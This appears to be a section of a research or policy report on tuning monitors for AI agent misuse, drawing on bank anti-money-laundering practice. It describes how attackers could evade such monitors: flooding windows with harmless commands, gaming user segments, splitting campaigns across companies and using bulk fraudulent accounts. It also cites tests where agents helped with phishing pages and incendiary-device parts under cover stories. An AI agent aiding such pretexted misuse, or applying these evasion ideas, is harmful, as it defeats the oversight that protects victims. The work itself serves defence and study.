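Software can add up payment amounts, but agent actions are text and code, which have no obvious sum. German banks also have to cover the laundering methods that the national authority publishes, so they start from a shared list. MITRE's catalogue can serve as such a list for cyberattacks, but other kinds of agent misuse have no list as well established.

Identities are less stable too. Banks ask customers for identity records, while accounts at AI companies are easy to obtain in bulk. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a summary of a bill discussed below, mentions Chinese AI companies that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The companies wanted to copy the models' abilities (a practice called distillation), not to attack anyone.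 But each account averaged about 670 exchanges (calculated), which an ordinary developer could also reach.

Normal behaviour can change suddenly when a company replaces the model behind its agent, because the new model may run more commands or check its work differently. The company also seldom hears about harm, because the victim of a break-in usually can't tell which agent the intruder used, if any. Banks hear about fraud from cardholders who notice a strange payment and call.

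Unlike a bank's payment records, agent logs contain the work itself and often the user's stated purpose. A stated purpose is weak evidence, because users can invent one. Isak and Dressman tested whether agents would supply the parts of an incendiary device when the requests mentioned science homework, a film prop and the restoration of an oil lamp. The work is stronger evidence. In their phishing test, one session produced a copy of a login page with a visible "demo" banner, and the request in a later session was to remove any demo content. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest that the demonstration was a pretext.

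### Windows, segments and peers

Time windows rely on similar customers doing comparable amounts in the same number of days, but agent users' activity varies widely. One user may run 50 actions in a day and another 50,000 overnight, which gives the second far more chances to trigger a false alert. A window measured in actions covers the same number of actions for every user, but an attacker can push old evidence out of it by running thousands of harmless commands. A company therefore needs two windows, one covering recent actions and a longer one, measured in days, that keeps only rare evidence.

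Segmenting customers depends on the bank knowing what its customers do. Jensen and Iosifidis describe how banks ask clients about their banking habits and build risk profiles from the answers, and how these profiles often determine when the bank next checks the information. An AI company can infer a user's segment from the work itself, such as web development or system administration. But users choose what they type, so an attacker could spend a week on security exercises to be placed in a segment where scanning networks is normal. Segments with lenient thresholds should therefore require outside proof, such as a client's written permission for a penetration test, which most users would never need to provide.

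Peer comparison may transfer best, because no user stands out if a new model makes every agent run twice as many commands. The peers have to be using the same model version, so the method works poorly in the first hours after a release, when there are few of them. Thousands of fraudulent accounts doing the same work may also become each other's peers and look normal, which matters more where accounts are cheap. The company should therefore also look for large groups of nearly identical accounts that appear suddenly.

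### Rules, budgets and costs

Scenario rules depend on experts knowing what the crime looks like. Magnet's capability lists are the closest equivalent for agents and have the same limitation. Isak and Dressman compare them to signature-based detection, which is precise and easy to interpret but can't recognise an attack that nobody has listed. The two researchers generated only phishing and incendiary-device attacks, so it is unclear how well experts could write lists for other kinds.

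Deloitte warns against tuning rules one at a time, because two rules may target the same scheme. Raising one threshold might not let the scheme through, but raising both would. A company with dozens of capability lists would have the same problem, so it should test any proposed change on all the lists together.

An alert budget needs the least adaptation because it only requires scores that rank more suspicious cases higher. However, the company should count cases rather than accounts. If each of 24,000 fraudulent accounts in a single campaign raised its own alert, a team that reads 2,000 alerts a week would need 12 weeks to read them all.

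Cost-based thresholds work for cards because the issuer knows roughly what a missed fraud costs. Deloitte considers the cost of a missed suspicious transaction the hardest quantity to determine in money laundering, and says that banks therefore tend to set thresholds by judgement. The cost of missed agent misuse is at least as uncertain. A company can still turn the earlier expected-cost rule around. If a review costs c and the weakest alert it reviews has a probability q of being correct, the company is treating a caught case as worth at least

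B = c / q.

With c at $20 and q at 0.1%, that is $20,000. If managers find this too much for some kinds of harm and too little for others, they should set separate thresholds.

Learning from reviewed alerts assumes that the reviewers' decisions are good labels. Deloitte built a model that tracks how long analysts spend on each alert, on the theory that a type they routinely dismiss without further investigation is probably harmless. But reviewers may also dismiss an alert quickly because they are tired. And some cases have no clear label, such as a student who tests a university's network without permission and then reports the weakness. Deloitte compares cases like this to mules, which a classifier can't sort as either horses or donkeys because they are a cross between the two.

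Reviewers of agent traces can record which fact settled a case, so that a model can learn from the reasons as well as the outcomes. The model should rely only on facts the company can check, such as a verified contract, because attackers will soon learn to type whatever explanation clears an alert.

### Below-the-line testing when harm is very rare

If a random sample of 300 cases from below the threshold contains no harmful ones, the 3/n rule given earlier puts an upper limit of about 1% on the share of harmful cases there. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases, again with no harmful ones.

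Banks can sometimes accept the looser limit. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, used samples of 264. Under the thesis's slightly stricter formula, a sample of that size with no hits would give a limit of 1.4% (calculated). The thesis's example tolerance was far higher, allowing up to 20% of the transactions below the threshold to be ones that an analyst would label as interesting.

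Agent misuse is too rare for this method. In the staged example from the previous section, 100 of 10 million account-weeks were harmful, and the first score flagged 70 of them, leaving 30 that the company doesn't know about. The table shows what the company could conclude if it reviewed a random sample of the unflagged account-weeks and found no harm, assuming that each review takes half an hour and a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year. All figures are calculated.

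| Clean sample | Upper limit on harmful share | Missed cases still possible | Lowest recall still possible | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99,000 | 0.07% | 4 person-weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 6.5% | 7.5 person-years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 41% | 75 person-years |

Even after 75 person-years of review, the company could not rule out missing more than half of all harmful account-weeks. A language model could read the sample far more cheaply, but if it recognised only half of the harmful cases, finding none would support an upper limit of only 1 in 50,000. A model similar to the one that produced the original scores would probably miss the same attacks.

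Sampling by score band helps estimate how many missed cases score just under the threshold. Suppose 24 of the 30 missed account-weeks are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. A random sample of 2,000 from this band would find about five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 54 for the whole band. Reviewing the sample would take 1,000 hours and produce a useful estimate, but it wouldn't cover the other six missed account-weeks, which are among almost 10 million with lower scores.

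Vis found a related danger in simulations. In a test on structuring, the share of unusual transactions went up and down as the score increased, instead of rising steadily. Two of the search methods typically chose a threshold about 14 steps too high on a scale of 20 when they sampled only the band just below each candidate threshold, because they treated a band with few unusual transactions as evidence that there were few further down. When they sampled everything below the threshold, they typically found the right one. However, unusual transactions were common in these simulations, at 13% in one case. At the base rates of agent misuse, a sample of everything below the threshold would almost always contain no misuse, so it would not keep a company from setting the threshold too high.

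Planted test cases can help estimate how many attacks the monitor misses. The company's testers open accounts, carry out known attacks against practice targets and check which ones trigger an alert. If the monitor catches 70 of 100 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of this kind is between 60% and 79% (95% confidence). The rarity of real attacks doesn't affect this calculation. If reviewers also confirm 70 real attacks among the alerts, the company can estimate that it missed between 19 and 47. This estimate is far more informative than one from 300,000 random reviews (calculated).

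The estimate holds only if the planted attacks are as hard to detect as real ones. If the monitor actually catches 35% of real attacks, it missed 130 besides the 70 confirmed cases, and the results on planted attacks would not reveal this. Testers can imitate known methods and try to invent new ones, but they can't sample from attacks that nobody has thought of. A company should therefore report recall for each type of planted attack rather than one reassuring average.

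Planted cases can test the reviewers of a below-the-line sample, as they can in the ordinary queue. One reason to test them is Deloitte's concern that a wish to keep costs low could influence how analysts judge the extra alerts.

Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic, which is close to planting. Their six testers also ran 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names in a separate deployment. Attacks planted in a live clustering monitor would leave behind suspicious material that could count against real users in the same cluster, so the company would have to delete that material after each test.

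### A threshold procedure for one agent service

Suppose a coding-agent service has a million weekly active accounts, and its reviewers can read 250 alerts a week. The table sketches how the service could set an alert threshold. The parts in the last column are untested, and so is the combination of steps.

| Step | Evidence behind it | Untested for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count by account-week, and also group similar requests across accounts | Brown and colleagues caught more campaigns this way in simulated traffic | Error rates among classes and teams doing similar work |
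| 2. Sort accounts by type of work and model version, and verify security testers | Banks use segments, and many of Uber's alerts came from its own testers | Effect on false alerts |
| 3. Remove duplicates, add up the highest scores, and let common evidence expire | The clustering monitor used the first two | Expiry periods |
| 4. Collect 30,000 benign account-weeks from different accounts, and check the highest scores by hand | Calibration theory | Whether the set stays representative |
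| 5. Set the first threshold by the alert budget | Long practice at banks and card issuers | Stability when attackers open accounts in bulk |
| 6. Have a stronger model re-examine flagged accounts | In Claude Code's auto mode, a second stage removed about 95% of false blocks | The same gain on whole accounts |
| 7. Record alerts without acting on them for several weeks | Anthropic tested its weapons classifiers this way | Aggregate alerts |
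| 8. Look for missed cases with score-band samples and planted attacks | Banks' below-the-line tests and attacks in simulated traffic | Planted attacks in a live service |
| 9. Recalibrate every quarter and at every model release | Banks' yearly reviews, which Deloitte describes | The best interval, and how far a release shifts scores |

The review budget determines the first score's threshold. If the company plans for 200 of its 250 weekly reviews to be false alerts, and the stronger model passes on 10% of the false alerts it receives, the first score can flag about 2,000 benign accounts a week, or 0.2%. In a calibration set of 30,000, that puts the threshold at about the 60th-highest score. Because 60 is a small count, the true rate could be between 0.15% and 0.25%, or 1,500 to 2,500 flags a week. The trial period in step 7 would measure the actual rate.

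The company can't use this calibration set for cluster scores because those scores change with the surrounding traffic. Brown and colleagues replayed the traffic from the beginning for every combination of settings they tried. The company would have to replay complete weeks of its own traffic in the same way, which takes more computation and requires storing more of users' work.

Step 9 can't be left until the next quarter when a new model is released, because the release can raise benign scores. If those scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold that flagged 0.2% of benign accounts would flag about 0.87%. Reviewers would receive around 870 false alerts a week instead of 200 (calculated).

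Before releasing a new model, the company can run the old and new models on the same benign tasks and compare the scores. In the first weeks after release, it could flag the highest-scoring 0.2% of accounts on the new version, whatever their scores. This keeps the workload steady but could hide a real wave of attacks. The company should therefore keep counting the accounts that exceed the old threshold, and review a sample of them if the number rises by more than expected from the comparison.

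At each recalibration, the company should also use the implied value B to decide whether the weakest alerts were worth reviewing. If they weren't, it can raise the threshold and spend the saved hours on planted attacks. If reviewers still find serious cases at the bottom of the queue, the budget is too small, and statistical work on the threshold won't fix that.

### Sharing alerts between developers

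An attacker can also divide a campaign between AI companies. Isak and Dressman tested attacks that each used a single model, and they expect that sending each piece of an attack to the model weakest at recognising it would be more effective. AI companies could respond by pooling alerts. Banking is a limited precedent for this because, as Deloitte notes, very few countries ensure that banks share details of suspicious transactions, so a bank normally learns only from the cases it found itself.

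AI companies already share some information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions plans to pilot sharing with other AI developers. Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes such sharing, which is generally proactive, from reporting an incident after the fact. An aggregate alert falls between the two, because it concerns a particular user but nobody has yet confirmed any harm.

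Antitrust law is one obstacle. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that companies' lawyers discourage cooperation because the law on contact between competitors is unclear. Its authors helped develop the bill they recommend, so they are not neutral. But they quote testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. They also cite a list of signals worth sharing, compiled by the think tank Center for a New American Security: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts.

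A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare prompts without revealing them. But ordinary hashes match only identical texts, so an attacker can avoid a match by changing one word. Behavioural patterns are harder to change but more likely to match innocent users.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they prove they cooperated in good faith and only to address certain AI security risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with chemical, biological or offensive cyber weapons, and serious risks to critical infrastructure. Sharing an alert about a small click farm would probably not qualify. The sponsors' summary says companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, while Just Security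 says this duty applies to coordinated delays in developing or releasing models. The difference matters because an alert is much less useful if a company has to wait before acting on it.

Sharing can greatly improve precision if the companies' errors are independent. Suppose harmful users use two companies' agents, and each company runs the earlier hypothetical monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, whose alerts are correct about 0.9% of the time. If both companies flag the same user, the probability of harm rises to about 45%. But if the same penetration testers trigger both monitors, so that the second flags 20% of the benign users the first flagged, the probability rises to only about 4% (all calculated).

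A shared alert should add to a user's score at the second company without triggering a suspension there. Otherwise an innocent user could lose access to several services at once because of one company's mistake, and would have to work out where it began. The company that raised the alert should also state the evidence for it, let it expire, and send a correction if an appeal succeeds. If it doesn't, the second company may flag the user because of the shared alert, and the first may then treat that flag as independent confirmation of its own mistaken alert.
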